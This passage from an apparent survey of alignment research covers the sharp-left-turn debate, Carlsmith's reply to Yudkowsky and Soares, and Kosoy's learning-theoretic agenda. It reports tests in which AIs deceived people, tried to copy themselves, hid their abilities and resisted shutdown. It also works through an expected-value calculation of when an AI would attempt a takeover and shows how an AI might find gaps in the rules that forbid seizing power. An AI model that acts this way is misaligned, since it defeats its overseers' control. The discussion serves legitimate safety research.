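Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepted that human abilities had jumped but thought the cause was specific to evolution. In most species, the animals of one generation perform many billions of learning steps, and almost everything they learn is lost when they die. Natural selection then slightly changes the mix of inherited traits, and the next generation starts again. Pope attributed the jump to humans finding a way to pass on what they had learned.

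A simple calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose each generation learns 1,000 useful things and passes on a fraction r of everything it knows. Its total knowledge eventually settles at

1,000 / (1 − r).

With r = 0, every generation ends up knowing 1,000 things. With r = 0.9, the total is 10,000. With r = 0.99, it is 100,000, a hundred times as much as with r = 0, although the brains in this example are no better at learning.

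Pope called this the exploitation of a one-time, enormous inefficiency. AI training has inefficiencies too, but he didn't think any were as large or as easy to exploit, because what a model learns stays in the model. He argued that developers could reproduce the causes of the human sharp left turn only by creating a second learner inside the first, giving it a goal that didn't include human values, letting it do billions of times more optimization than the training that produced it, and leaving it unsupervised. He thought AI might still accelerate in other ways, such as by running its own rapid biological experiments to gather training data.

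The essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, which brought it several replies. In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz objected that having an explanation for one jump is no reason to stop using evolution as evidence. He argued that this standard would rule out nearly every argument from historical precedent. A defender of Pope's argument answered that two cases can look alike but have entirely separate causes. In the defender's example, a carmaker fits landmines as hubcaps for reasons that affect no other carmaker, so its results are no evidence about the rest of the industry.

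Pope's argument is the stronger one on the speed of the jump, since a precedent is much weaker evidence once its cause is known to be absent. But it is still an open question whether the cause is absent. One participant in the discussion of Pope's essay agreed that culture explained the human jump and still expected something similar in AI. The scientific revolution also stands out in human history, and it came long after culture. An AI that has read most of the internet might likewise come to understand enough to tell which parts are worth learning from, and then suddenly learn far more from what it has already read.

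### Learning with nobody to mark the answers

Byrnes's review in January 2025 centred on a related objection. He argued that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, although they had received no new data. He thought Pope had explained only how people generate and pass on ideas, while progress also requires them to select the good ideas and build on those without limit.

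Some AI systems could already teach themselves in narrow areas. The chess program AlphaZero could learn from games against itself because a built-in simulator always determined who had won. Other systems learned to prove theorems using software that checks each proof perfectly. Pope, whom Byrnes quotes, thought a system could teach itself in any domain where it is better at recognizing good work than at producing it, by making many attempts and training on the best.

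The quality of the checker limits how far this can go. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 proofs, of which 100 are correct, 50 contain a subtle error that the checker always misses, and the rest are obviously wrong. The checker accepts 150, so a third of the proofs the AI learns from are faulty. If it learns to write proofs like the accepted ones, a third of its next batch will be faulty too, and further rounds won't reduce that share.

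Byrnes thought people had something better, which he called discernment. This is a sense of which ideas are plausible and coherent, and it improves with practice. Mathematicians relied on it to build modern mathematics before proof-checking software existed, and it also works in law, strategy and philosophy, where no perfect checker is available. Byrnes held that, at the time of writing, no publicly available model yet combined all three ingredients to a significant degree.

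One critic of this argument expected self-directed learning to arrive gradually, because laboratories already used crude versions of it and would improve them whenever they ran short of data. Byrnes also thought a gradual change more likely than a single dramatic training run. He took the "turn" to be the point at which an AI can keep discovering things without people, however long it takes to get there.

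This argument gives Soares's claim a mechanism that doesn't depend on evolution. A system that keeps making discoveries keeps gaining new options, which take it further from the situations in which people trained and tested it. It stays competent in new situations because the methods that expose false beliefs work everywhere, but it has no comparable method for exposing a bad goal.

Byrnes agreed with Pope that natural selection is a poor model of AI training, and replaced it with a story about a demigod called Ev, who designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and innate drives such as a dislike of pain and a taste for sugar. She tests the design in the Africa of the time, finds that it works, and comes back in 2025. Her role is closer than natural selection's to that of AI programmers, who write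 a learning algorithm and choose its rewards, then leave the rest to learning.

In Byrnes's thought experiment, Ev, who designed humans, finds them drinking Coca-Cola, exploring imaginary landscapes in video games, and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Some people in the real debate think she should be pleased anyway. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have argued that humans still have children, haven't gone extinct, and may yet spread across the galaxy. Byrnes replied that the question of whether she should be pleased has no answer, because many different purposes would have led her to the same design. If people one day replaced their DNA with something immune to cancer, she might be delighted or horrified. Either way she would be surprised, and he expects AI programmers to be surprised as well.

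Surprising behavior isn't necessarily catastrophic. One reader pointed out that people still avoid pain and injury, even though the threat once came from lions and now comes from cars, and expected a well-trained AI to keep a rule against killing humans in the same way. The story of Ev can't settle this, because it shows that a designer may fail to predict where her creations' motives will lead, but not which motives will last.

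### The opposite claim

Beren Millidge argued that the opposite is likely in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024). As Byrnes summarizes the argument, it is usually easier to know what people want than to know how to bring it about. For example, Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. By this argument, an AI that learns such preferences from human feedback and human writing will have preferences about many things it can't yet do, and can ask when it is unsure.

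One explanation, given in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, is that training favors simple solutions, which helps intelligent behavior carry over to new situations more than it helps aligned behavior. On this view, the main danger is an AI that understands what its supervisors want but pursues something else. The warehouse robot, for example, might know that people care about fragile contents and still care about red boxes itself.

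Byrnes concluded that the two sides were mostly answering different questions. Millidge and Pope ask what an AI will do if it is robustly motivated to obey or to help, while Soares and Yudkowsky ask whether that motivation will survive when the AI repeatedly changes its own concepts and options. Much depends on how closely people supervise the AI. If they take part in every step, they can decide what they think of each discovery before the AI acts on it. Ev, who stands for evolution in Byrnes's analogy, could not do this because Ev was away for 100,000 years.

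When Byrnes wrote, people supervised AI closely, but this only partly reassured him because many of the same people hoped for AIs that would speed up alignment research tenfold or replace the researchers. He thought only an AI that could run the whole cycle of discovery unaided could do that, so anyone counting on one would already have to know how to make it safe.

He considered two further reasons for optimism. The first was that an AI might apply its full ingenuity to a technical problem without ever rethinking its own motives, which he thought neither safe by default nor hopeless. The second was that developers might do better than Ev, who couldn't make people want genetic fitness as such, by picking out a suitable concept inside a trained AI and making it the AI's goal. But that goal would have to withstand repeated waves of new ideas without correction, and he knew of no precedent for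 this.

One reader thought the comparison with evolution overlooked how much more detailed the instructions are now. Evolution supplied a few crude drives, whereas language models learn from millions of personal stories, court judgments and works of philosophy. The reader also expected slow progress because Toby Ord had estimated that the computing power needed for training rises as the 20th power of the desired accuracy, so doubling accuracy would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much. The reader thought this would give developers time to correct each generation of models before the next.

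Byrnes answered that this was a trend in a different quantity. Human brains have changed little in 100,000 years, yet humans have gone from making stone tools to having nuclear weapons. An AI that can learn by itself might improve as dramatically with no additional computing power in its design. The reader accepted the distinction but still doubted that such a change would come without warning.

### How far an alien mind can be trusted

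In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case for a general audience in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training gives an AI many strange drives that happen to score well in training. At least one of these drives will probably be open-ended, they argue, so the AI will always have some use for more matter and energy, and humans will lose everything. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied the same year in the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, shortly before he took a job at the AI company Anthropic.

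Carlsmith accepted that AI motives may well be strange, and that a world optimized extremely hard for slightly wrong values would probably be worthless to people. But he thought developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions safely, and that this goal leaves more room for error. Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some odd cases. The second AI is dangerous only if it meets one of those cases and the difference leads it to seize power. Image classifiers process pictures differently than people do, and certain doctored images fool them, but they correctly identify most new photographs of cats.

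He also questioned the step from wanting more to taking over. An AI's decision depends on how satisfied it is with behaving well, how much it objects to the means of taking power, and how much it fears failure, as well as on its ambition. To use invented numbers, suppose that a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI, a failed one −50, and obedience 60, and that it dislikes the necessary methods by 20. With even odds, an attempt is worth

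0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 − 20 = 5,

and the AI obeys. If it is 99 percent sure of success, the attempt is worth 78.5 and it rebels. Carlsmith thought the book had assumed an AI so dominant that taking over costs it practically nothing. He was mostly concerned with less powerful systems that people can still restrain, and which might help them with later ones.

Carlsmith himself raised the most serious difficulty for his position. An AI that will do anything that serves its goals except what its rules forbid tends to find the nearest thing they fail to forbid. If the rules forbid 999 of every 1,000 plans for seizing power and the AI has only ten such plans available, the rules will probably block them all. If it has 5,000 available, about five will get through. Carlsmith hopes that developers can restrict an AI's opportunities to seize power. He also expects many of the most important kinds of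 bad behavior to be fairly easy to identify and forbid in advance, with other AIs helping to find gaps in the instructions. He concedes that some commercially valuable AIs will have to pursue distant goals persistently, which is where the problem is worst.

His evidence was the behavior of systems available in 2025. They had learned concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, whereas no early human had any concept of genetic fitness for natural selection to use. Fairly basic training had then produced good behavior that extended reasonably well to new situations. Carlsmith complained that pessimists counted Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence that alignment is hard, but didn't count the rarity of such incidents as evidence that it is easy.

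He acknowledged that in various tests AIs had deceived people, tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hidden their abilities and resisted shutdown. They had mostly done so for recognizable aims, such as being helpful or finishing the task. He had seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a strange long-term goal, though he warned that this could change fast. Some reasoning transcripts from research on AI scheming by OpenAI and the testing group Apollo did give him a creepy sense of an alien mind.

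These observations are direct evidence about whether trained motives carry over from one kind of situation to another, but they are much less informative about the situation Soares has in mind. In nearly all of them, the AI had no real chance of escaping human control, and an AI that intended to rebel later might behave the same way. Carlsmith treats this kind of deception as a separate problem and is very worried about it. For AIs that aren't deceiving anyone, he wants experimenters to train systems on one range of choices and measure how they behave on others, as they already do with images.

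How much such experiments can establish depends on the size of the final step. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to be enormous, because a superintelligence would have more options and so would constantly face unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith thinks developers might raise an AI's abilities only while it has no chance to go rogue, then train and test it at the ability level they intend to use. That would remove much of the leap from OpenMind's story, but it wouldn't help with the kind of AI Byrnes describes, which keeps learning after release.

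Carlsmith still called it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives, and wanted to move quickly to systems whose motives people can understand and control more precisely. The pessimists had argued that slightly wrong values, pursued to the limit, lead to a worthless world. But he thought they had yet to show that a slightly wrong disposition to accept correction probably leads to a catastrophic grab for power, even when it produces identical behavior in training. He added that any such argument would have to fit machine learning's existing success with unfamiliar cases.

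## The learning-theoretic case for a mathematical theory of agents, 2023 to 2026

Soares, Pope and Carlsmith disagreed about how an AI's competence and motives would carry over to unfamiliar situations, and none of them had a theorem that could settle it. Vanessa Kosoy seeks theorems through the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme she first described in 2018. It draws on learning theory, the branch of computer science that proves how much data a learner needs before it performs well, and on the study of how much computation a problem takes. Kosoy (2023) restated the agenda in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, partly because people were confused about how its mathematics related to alignment.

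### Three reasons and a dilemma

Kosoy wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and she gives three reasons why alignment needs one. The first is that researchers could model an AI design and prove that it is aligned, or at least support a precise conjecture that it is, as cryptographers do with codes. A proof wouldn't make anyone certain, but whether to trust the AI would then depend on whether the model's assumptions hold. Her analogy for a failed assumption is a provably secure protocol whose user picks a birthday as the password, which removes the protection even though the proof is still correct.

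Her second reason is that researchers can't extrapolate from data alone to larger models, other architectures or new kinds of task, which was also Wentworth's worry. She doesn't require the theory to predict numbers from scratch, and thinks that researchers can extrapolate very well by combining theory with experiment. Her third reason is that a theory supplies concepts. People think more clearly about engines once they know what heat, work and entropy are, even if they never calculate anything. MIRI called much the same benefit deconfusion.

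These reasons show that a theory would be useful, but not that alignment is impossible without one. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines were pumping water out of mines a century before Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of heat engines in 1824. Kosoy has a further argument that, if correct, would show that the theory is necessary.

People often ask her how a particular puzzle on her list bears on alignment. She answers that every fundamental question about agency does. If an AI lacks an aspect of intelligent agency that nobody understands, it is probably too weak to protect humanity. If it has that aspect, its builders don't know why or how, and it is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target and anything they failed to account for is likely to make them miss. Demski and Garrabrant had declined to tie each of their puzzles to a specific failure, and under this argument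 they wouldn't need to.

The first half of the dilemma depends on what people want the AI for. Kosoy has in mind an agent that models the world and makes plans to protect humanity from unaligned AI. Carlsmith wants AIs that follow instructions safely and help people with the next generation of systems. An AI that lacks some aspect of agency might be good enough for that, and easier to restrain.

The second half of the dilemma depends on how often a gap in understanding spoils an AI's goals. Suppose an AI has ten aspects that its builders don't understand, each with an independent 20 percent chance of making it unaligned. The chance that it turns out aligned is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. If each aspect has a 2 percent chance instead, that rises to 0.98^10, or about 82 percent. Nobody knows the real figures. Kosoy expects high ones because the target is small, but Carlsmith's dispute with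 Yudkowsky and Soares was largely about how small it is. The dilemma is a decent answer to the complaint that some puzzle is irrelevant. It doesn't prove that alignment has to wait for the theory, and since it makes every open question relevant, it can't help anyone choose which to work on first.

Marcus Ogren, who disclosed that he is married to Kosoy, made a more modest case in the comments on the agenda. He argued that even an unfinished theory could reveal dangers that nobody had noticed, or supply tools that other researchers could use piecemeal. He considered this outcome clearly worse than a provably aligned AI but far more likely.

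### AIXI and the cost of computation

The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes. A program L bits long starts with a weight of about 2^−L, so a program ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. This formalizes Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. AIXI then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across all the programs.

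Kosoy finds five gaps in this ideal. AIXI needs unlimited computation, is not guaranteed to do well in its actual environment, has goals that concern only its own observations, describes the world from its own privileged viewpoint, and provides no satisfactory way to recognize other agents. Most of these restate, in learning-theoretic terms, the problems that arise when an agent designed as separate from its environment is part of it.

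The first gap is the part of embedded world-models that concerns an agent's size. AIXI can't run on any computer, because some programs never finish and there is no general way to tell which. Limiting the programs' running time makes the agent computable, but it is typically still far too slow to use.

Hirahara and Nanashima constructed an algorithm that extrapolates the output of any unknown randomized program with running time t, in time that grows only as a fixed power of t. It relies on the strong assumption that computers can quickly calculate, in average cases, a string's time-bounded complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest fast program that prints it. Kosoy notes that researchers have connected the difficulty of this calculation to the existence of one-way functions, on which modern cryptography relies. Confidence in modern encryption is therefore a reason to doubt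 the assumption.

Fast learning algorithms with guarantees exist for simple worlds. Theorists describe these worlds as Markov decision processes, which consist of a list of states and, for each state and action, the probabilities of what happens next. The list soon becomes too long, since twenty objects with ten possible states each have 10^20 joint states. Kosoy wants a "frugal" language that can describe rich worlds briefly by exploiting their structure, such as parts that don't interact or processes on different time scales. Good plans must still be quick to find in this language. She had several candidates in 2023, but in a later review of her own article she wrote that the problem was still very much open.

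### Traps and passwords

AIXI is by definition the best agent on average across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. But an agent operates in only one environment, and might do badly there. Learning theorists usually want a regret bound, which limits how much reward a learner loses over T steps compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step shrinks toward zero. The gap between doing well on average and doing well in the actual environment is also part of the problem of embedded world-models, which includes the question of what guarantees a learner can have when it can't consider every possible world.

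Kosoy suspects that some guarantee of this kind explains why people can do so much that evolution never selected them for. Soares explained the same fact with his attractor well. A regret bound for rich environments would make Soares's claim about capabilities exact, since it would specify how quickly an agent masters an environment that nobody prepared it for. But the bound would hold for any reward the agent pursues, so it wouldn't address his claim about goals.

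For some sets of environments, no such bound exists. Kosoy gives an example in which the agent's first action is irreversible. In environment 1, action A leads to a bad state forever and action B leads to a good state forever. In environment 2, the actions are swapped. She uses rewards of 1 and −1, but the arithmetic is simpler if the good state pays 1 per step and the bad state pays 0. An agent that takes A with probability p then loses an average of

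p per step in environment 1, and 1 − p per step in environment 2.

These add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. Every policy therefore loses at least half the achievable reward in one of the two environments. The agent finds out which environment it is in only after it can no longer do anything about it.

Theorists call an action like this a trap, and most regret bounds assume that there are none. The assumption is awkward for alignment, since much of what people fear from AI can't be undone. Kosoy points out that the agent can't simply take the action that is best on average, because when there are traps, approximating that action is intractable in general, even with only a few simple hypotheses. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* presents the two states as Heaven and Hell, and concludes that neither ordinary learning theory nor Kosoy's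 extension of it has a good model of what an agent should do when there might be traps.

A reader of the agenda objected that living things cope with traps all the time. Species evolve a fear of cliffs because some of their members fall off, people poke a suspicious object with a stick before picking it up, and scientists test a dangerous theory by its harmless predictions. The reader is right that the two-environment example leaves out the real-world clues that make this possible. The example shows that no guarantee can cover every environment, but one might still cover environments with enough regularity.

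In one of Kosoy's proposals, which resembles the stick, an agent starts with some actions that its designers know are safe and discovers more safe actions as it explores them. Its performance is compared only with what an agent could achieve using actions discoverable in this way. She concedes that with a rich set of hypotheses, the agent could establish safety only approximately.

Ruling out traps isn't enough to get a good regret bound. Kosoy imagines a terminal that accepts a password one bit at a time. The correct password leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and a wrong one returns the agent to an empty screen. A 20-bit password has 2^20 = 1,048,576 values, so an agent that tries them in turn needs about 524,000 attempts on average, or more than ten million keystrokes. It can't do better, because each wrong guess rules out only one password.

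The environment is nonetheless very simple. Its shortest description has length K, which is about the length of the password plus a constant. Its diameter τ, the longest expected time needed to get from one state to another, is 20 steps. Kosoy says it would be natural to hope for a regret bound proportional to

K^α × τ^β × T^δ, with δ less than 1.

If α and β were both 1, a 40-bit password would raise this bound by a factor of about four. But the average number of attempts would rise by a factor of about a million, so no bound of this form can hold.

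Kosoy blames the way the bound counts information. The password is random, so no agent could infer it, however intelligent, and a fair bound would count only structure the agent could have learned. She suggests using "sophistication", a measure from the theory of algorithms that separates the structured part of a description from the random part. A record of a million coin flips takes about a million bits to describe, but almost none of them describe structure. She hopes for a regret bound in which the structured part counts heavily and the random part is treated as unavoidable bad luck, but she hasn't proved one.

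### When no hypothesis is true

Even without traps or passwords, regret bounds normally assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. An agent much smaller than its world has to learn without this assumption. Other agents make the problem harder, because if Alice and Bob simulate each other, neither simulation finishes.

Nonrealizability can make a learner discard a correct belief. In one example, every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no known rule. Before each bit, the learner can bet one point at even odds on 0 or 1, or sit out. It starts with two hypotheses that it considers equally likely. Under the first, even bits are always 0 and odd bits are 0 with 99 percent probability, and under the second, every bit is a fair coin flip.

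Suppose that ten of the first twenty odd bits are 0 and ten are 1. The first hypothesis gave the 40 bits seen so far a probability of

0.99^10 × 0.01^10 ≈ 9 × 10^−21,

and the coin-flip hypothesis gave them a probability of

0.5^40 ≈ 9 × 10^−13.

The learner now favours the coin-flip hypothesis by about 100 million to one, so it expects no gain from betting on any bit. It could have won a point on every even bit, but the only hypothesis that was right about them was badly wrong about the odd bits.

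Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, solves this problem by letting a hypothesis leave some things open. A hypothesis is now a set of probability distributions. In this case the set contains every distribution under which the even bits are 0, whatever the odd bits do. The agent judges each action by its worst expected reward across the set, and chooses the action for which this is highest:

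max over actions a of [min over distributions μ in the set of E_μ(reward from a)].

A bet on 0 wins one point on every even bit under every distribution in the set. Any bet on an odd bit might lose, so the agent doesn't bet on those. It is sure to win 500 points in 1,000 bits, and no sequence of odd bits can count against its hypothesis.

Ordinary Bayesian learning can sometimes do this too, if it includes enough hypotheses. Kosoy cites a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that a version of AIXI's prediction method learns to predict a part of a sequence that follows a computable rule, even if the rest follows none, so it would learn the even bits. But the method is uncomputable, and the proof covers only prediction. Kosoy lists extending the result to agents and to limited computation as open problems.

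Another approach compares the learner with the hypothesis on its list that is closest to the truth. The regret then includes a term proportional to that distance times T. If the closest hypothesis is off by 0.1 per step, the bound allows a loss of 100,000 points over a million steps, and longer training doesn't reduce the allowed loss per step. Kosoy thinks infra-Bayesianism can express this approach as a special case. Infra-Bayesianism can also handle environments in which someone acts on a prediction of the agent's behaviour, like the interviewer who can tell that an applicant would steal. This connects it to the embedded-agency problem of decision theory.

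Vinayak Pathak questioned part of the motivation. He accepts that a learner can't simulate a process more complex than itself, but he isn't sure when learning requires exact simulation. The example partly supports him, since an agent can benefit from the even bits even if it can't produce the odd ones. But the agent still needs a way to represent partial knowledge, and infra-Bayesianism is one precise proposal for that.

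An agent that plans for the worst can still do well in favourable conditions if one of its hypotheses describes them. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that an agent with low regret on all of them will do about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees. Suppose the odd bits are all 1, and the agent has a second hypothesis that covers this. It should then earn close to 1,000 points per 1,000 bits in the long run. If none of its hypotheses covers the odd bits, the theory guarantees only about 500, even though a better-informed agent could earn twice as much.

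Appel and Kosoy accept this weaker standard because a more ambitious one is unattainable. Researchers who study adversarial environments typically compare the learner with the best action in hindsight, but in some of these environments, regret measured this way grows exponentially with episode length. Kosoy has also conjectured that a few simple axioms single out the worst-case rule, which she thinks would ease doubts about whether it is the right rule.

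### What the 2025 papers proved

In Appel and Kosoy's setting, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, observes the outcome and collects a reward. The outcome can follow any distribution that the true hypothesis allows, and this distribution can change in response to the agent's past actions. One of their examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but not the people around it, who may also react to its earlier behaviour in ways that are hard to predict.

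Appel and Kosoy's algorithm keeps a running estimate of how the environment behaves. It then looks for a mixture of actions that limits regret under every hypothesis compatible with the estimate and also produces evidence against the others. Compatibility depends on the direction of the comparison. An estimate that the next bit will be 1 with probability 0.7 is compatible with the hypothesis that the bit could be anything, but an environment free to do anything needn't behave like a coin with probability 0.7. Appel and Kosoy therefore use an asymmetric measure of distance, which is zero when one set of distributions lies inside the other. Their estimation method imitates a prediction market, which Kosoy sees as a link to logical induction.

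They proved an upper and a lower bound on regret. There is a gap between the two, but together they determine which sets of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret that grows as a power of T smaller than 1. The upper bound also improves on earlier results in special cases. For a Markov decision process with S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and T episodes, the old and new bounds are, up to constants and logarithms,

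H² × (S × A × T²)^(1/3) and H × (S³ × A × T)^(1/2).

With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, the old formula gives about 3.7 million and the new one about 700,000. The new bound also grows more slowly as training continues. But the algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret that grows with the square root of T.

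*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a simpler problem in which the learner only predicts. The learner names a set of possible outcomes, and the prediction is correct if the set contains the actual outcome and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. For example, physics limits how a parked car can move in the next moment, but the driver decides whether it moves. A learner that predicts only that the car will stay parked is overconfident, and one whose set includes a sudden jump to highway speed is underconfident.

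She proved that every set of hypotheses falls into one of three classes. Over N predictions, the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes either stays below a constant, grows roughly as √N, or grows in proportion to N. In the second class, the best learner makes on the order of 1,000 mistakes at worst in a million predictions, so it is still useful. In the third, even the best learner's worst-case error rate doesn't fall as it makes more predictions.

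Ambiguity can make learning much harder. Kosoy describes n places where a 0 or a 1 can appear, and n hypotheses, each of which allows only 1 at one particular place and either value everywhere else. If n is 1,024, a learner with ordinary single-valued hypotheses makes at most 10 mistakes, because it can choose its predictions so that each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining hypotheses. With these ambiguous hypotheses, it may make 1,023, because seeing a 0 where it predicted only 1 rules out just one hypothesis, and seeing a 1 where it allowed both values rules out none.

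The paper assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, so it doesn't solve nonrealizability in general. But it makes the assumption easier to satisfy, because a hypothesis about cars no longer has to include a theory of drivers. Kosoy described the work as preliminary progress toward the frugal language. She was still looking for people to join her in January 2026, when the research organization PIBBSS took applications for her mentorship, according to a link from her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*.

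### Goals, viewpoints and other agents

These papers give the agent a reward it can calculate from its actions and observations. People also care about things they never observe, such as how many people have malaria. AIXI can't have such a goal because its utility function depends only on its actions and observations. Kosoy calls this the problem of value ontology. It belongs partly to embedded world-models and partly to robust delegation, since someone who asks a machine to reduce malaria wants fewer people to be sick, and a drop in reported cases alone wouldn't achieve that.

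Scoring each observation by the average value of the worlds in which it could occur is the obvious fix, but a guarantee about that average is not a guarantee about the world the agent is in. Suppose a monitor shows no malaria, and there is a 90 percent chance that nobody is sick and a 10 percent chance that the monitor is broken and a million people are. The observation then counts as 100,000 cases, which is the number in neither possible world. Different agents also have different observations, so if goals are about observations, there is no way to state that an AI and its user want the same thing. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) had solved part of the problem by proving a regret bound for an agent that can't see its reward directly but can estimate it through experiments, which may mean giving up some reward.

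AIXI is also peculiar in looking for the simplest program that generates its own observations. Physicists look for simple laws about particles and fields, which would become very complicated if they had to describe the colours falling on one person's retina. Kosoy calls this special treatment of the agent's viewpoint "Cartesian privilege" and credits Demski and Garrabrant with related earlier work. The idea is a restatement of the basic difference between an agent outside the world and one inside it.

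She worries that privilege could make an AI dangerous. An influential AI might conclude that somebody is simulating it, because simulators would be interested in such an agent. Paul Christiano had described how such a belief might lead an AI to serve its imagined simulators. The AI's user, who starts from a different viewpoint, would have no reason to share the belief.

The last gap is that AIXI is a standard for ideal agents, and people also need a way to recognize real ones. Recognizing them is necessary for detecting mesa-optimizers, which is part of subsystem alignment, and for learning what humans want, which is part of robust delegation. Wentworth's selection theorems have a similar purpose. One difficulty is that any behaviour is optimal for the goal of behaving in exactly that way, so even a rock would count as a perfect agent.

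Kosoy proposes scoring a system by how well its behaviour serves some goal, with a penalty for how long the goal and the accompanying beliefs take to describe. A goal that lists everything a rock does takes as long to describe as the rock's behaviour, so it does not raise the rock's score. A chess program scores better because "win at chess" is a short description of a goal that explains many complicated moves.

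One reader pointed out that a very short program can be an extremely capable agent if it searches for long enough, but would score low on this measure because the score can't exceed the program's length by much. Kosoy agreed that this was important and said a realistic version would have to account for computing time. Another reader challenged her conjecture that an ideal agent's behaviour essentially determines its goal. She conceded that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false", since changing how much an agent values the results of an action it never takes can leave its behaviour unchanged. She suggested repairs, but a further comment gave two quite different goals that produce the same behaviour under reasonable assumptions. These objections matter because her proposal for an aligned AI depends on inferring goals from behaviour.

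### Physicalist Superimitation

That proposal is based on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a framework in which hypotheses describe the universe and the computations taking place in it. An agent is one of those computations, so the framework needs no privileged viewpoint. Goals can refer to which computations are running, so different agents' values can be expressed in the same terms.

The framework initially required an agent's values to satisfy the monotonicity principle, which Kosoy called a bizarre constraint. Roughly, an agent can't count it as bad that a computation is running. This rules out a preference most people would have, that nobody run a detailed simulation of a person being tortured. In her later review, Kosoy called the constraint by far the biggest issue with the framework and reported a proposed solution.

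Physicalist Superimitation is her informal design for an AI that learns its user's goals and pursues them more effectively than the user can. For example, an AI that imitated a chess player would copy the player's blunders, but one that superimitated the player would infer that the player wanted to win and play better moves.

The AI considers many hypotheses about the universe. For each, it identifies all the agents, picks out its user, and infers what that user wants. It discards any hypothesis in which it finds no user, or more than one. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, using the user's goals in each remaining hypothesis. This describes what the AI should optimize, and Kosoy expects a practical AI to approximate it with an algorithm that nobody has yet designed.

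The AI identifies the user through cause and effect. It might start up in a room with one person, who reads everything it displays while it watches them through a camera. No other agent would affect the AI, and be affected by it, so directly. The AI would infer goals only from the user's life before the AI could influence it, so it would have no reason to change what the user wants. Kosoy warns that the room must contain no other agents.

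The design assumes that people have goals definite enough to infer. Kosoy answers doubts about this by arguing that anyone who asks whether an AI is good, or which design to choose, is already treating people as agents with values. She compares human goals to the Sun's centre of mass, which is useful in astronomy even though it has no perfectly exact definition. If a person is really several agents, she thinks they may cooperate closely enough to act as one, and she would extend the theory only if this simpler model failed. Her reply justifies using the model but doesn't guarantee that a powerful optimizer could safely act on it. Wentworth's argument about slightly wrong goals applies here too.

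The design also assumes that the AI and the user would reach similar beliefs. Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe will if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. For instance, anyone simulating Alice would also have to simulate Bob, whom Alice can see, so Alice and Bob would assign similar probabilities to being simulated. The argument applies to the AI's user only if humans are physicalist agents, and Kosoy doesn't know whether they are. If they aren't, she would need a different framework or a way to translate human goals into physicalist ones.

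She thinks the design matters less than the theory behind it, which she expects people to use to analyse many other proposals. She offers the design as one example of how theory could lead to a complete solution, and claims that it is the only approach with an account of how to stop harmful goals from arising inside the AI. That claim is premature, because the account depends on a conjecture about beliefs, a measure of agency that still needs revision and an unsettled view of what kind of agents people are.

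### How far the theorems are from neural networks

None of this work yet provides a guarantee about a trained neural network. Appel and Kosoy's bound for Markov decision processes is informative with 10 states. But for the twenty objects with 10^20 joint states, even with only 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, it guarantees an average loss below one point per episode only after more than 10^62 episodes. Hypotheses that exploit structure could do far better, which is why Kosoy wants the frugal language. The bound also assumes that the environment resets with each episode, so the agent can't do permanent damage.

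Kosoy thinks that transformers, the networks behind language models, may already learn as if they had the kind of prior she is looking for. If so, a theory of deep learning might reveal what that prior is. She still ranks this research lower, because many academics are already doing it and a breakthrough could make AI more capable. *Learning Theory*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), starts with trained systems instead. It calls for research on how training and a network's built-in tendencies shape its behaviour in new settings, so that developers can control that behaviour. This research is much closer to the question Soares and Carlsmith were arguing about, although it wouldn't explain what an ideal agent is.

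Other critics accepted the goal but doubted how much progress had been made. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* called the general guarantees available at the time pretty weak, but allowed that the theory might be bringing researchers closer to an answer. Appel and Kosoy have since strengthened the guarantees considerably, but the problems of traps and efficient computation remain unsolved. A reviewer of Kosoy's article called the agenda "aesthetically nice" but thought that studying safety in the setting of AIXI was overrated as a way to reduce existential risk, compared with agendas that rely on automating research.

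Kosoy is fairly optimistic that the agenda leads to a solution, and says that no obstacle so far has cast doubt on the whole project, though most of the work remains. She plans to finish the foundations first, then study the alignment design in toy models with unrealistic assumptions, and gradually make those assumptions realistic. The final system might or might not resemble deep learning. The possible approaches range from formally verifying the guarantees in the finished code to building something only loosely based on the theory and arguing that the differences don't matter. With the latter approach, confidence in the AI would again depend on the kind of informal reasoning that she wanted proofs to replace, though about fewer questions.

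## Abstraction as the central problem, 2023 to 2025

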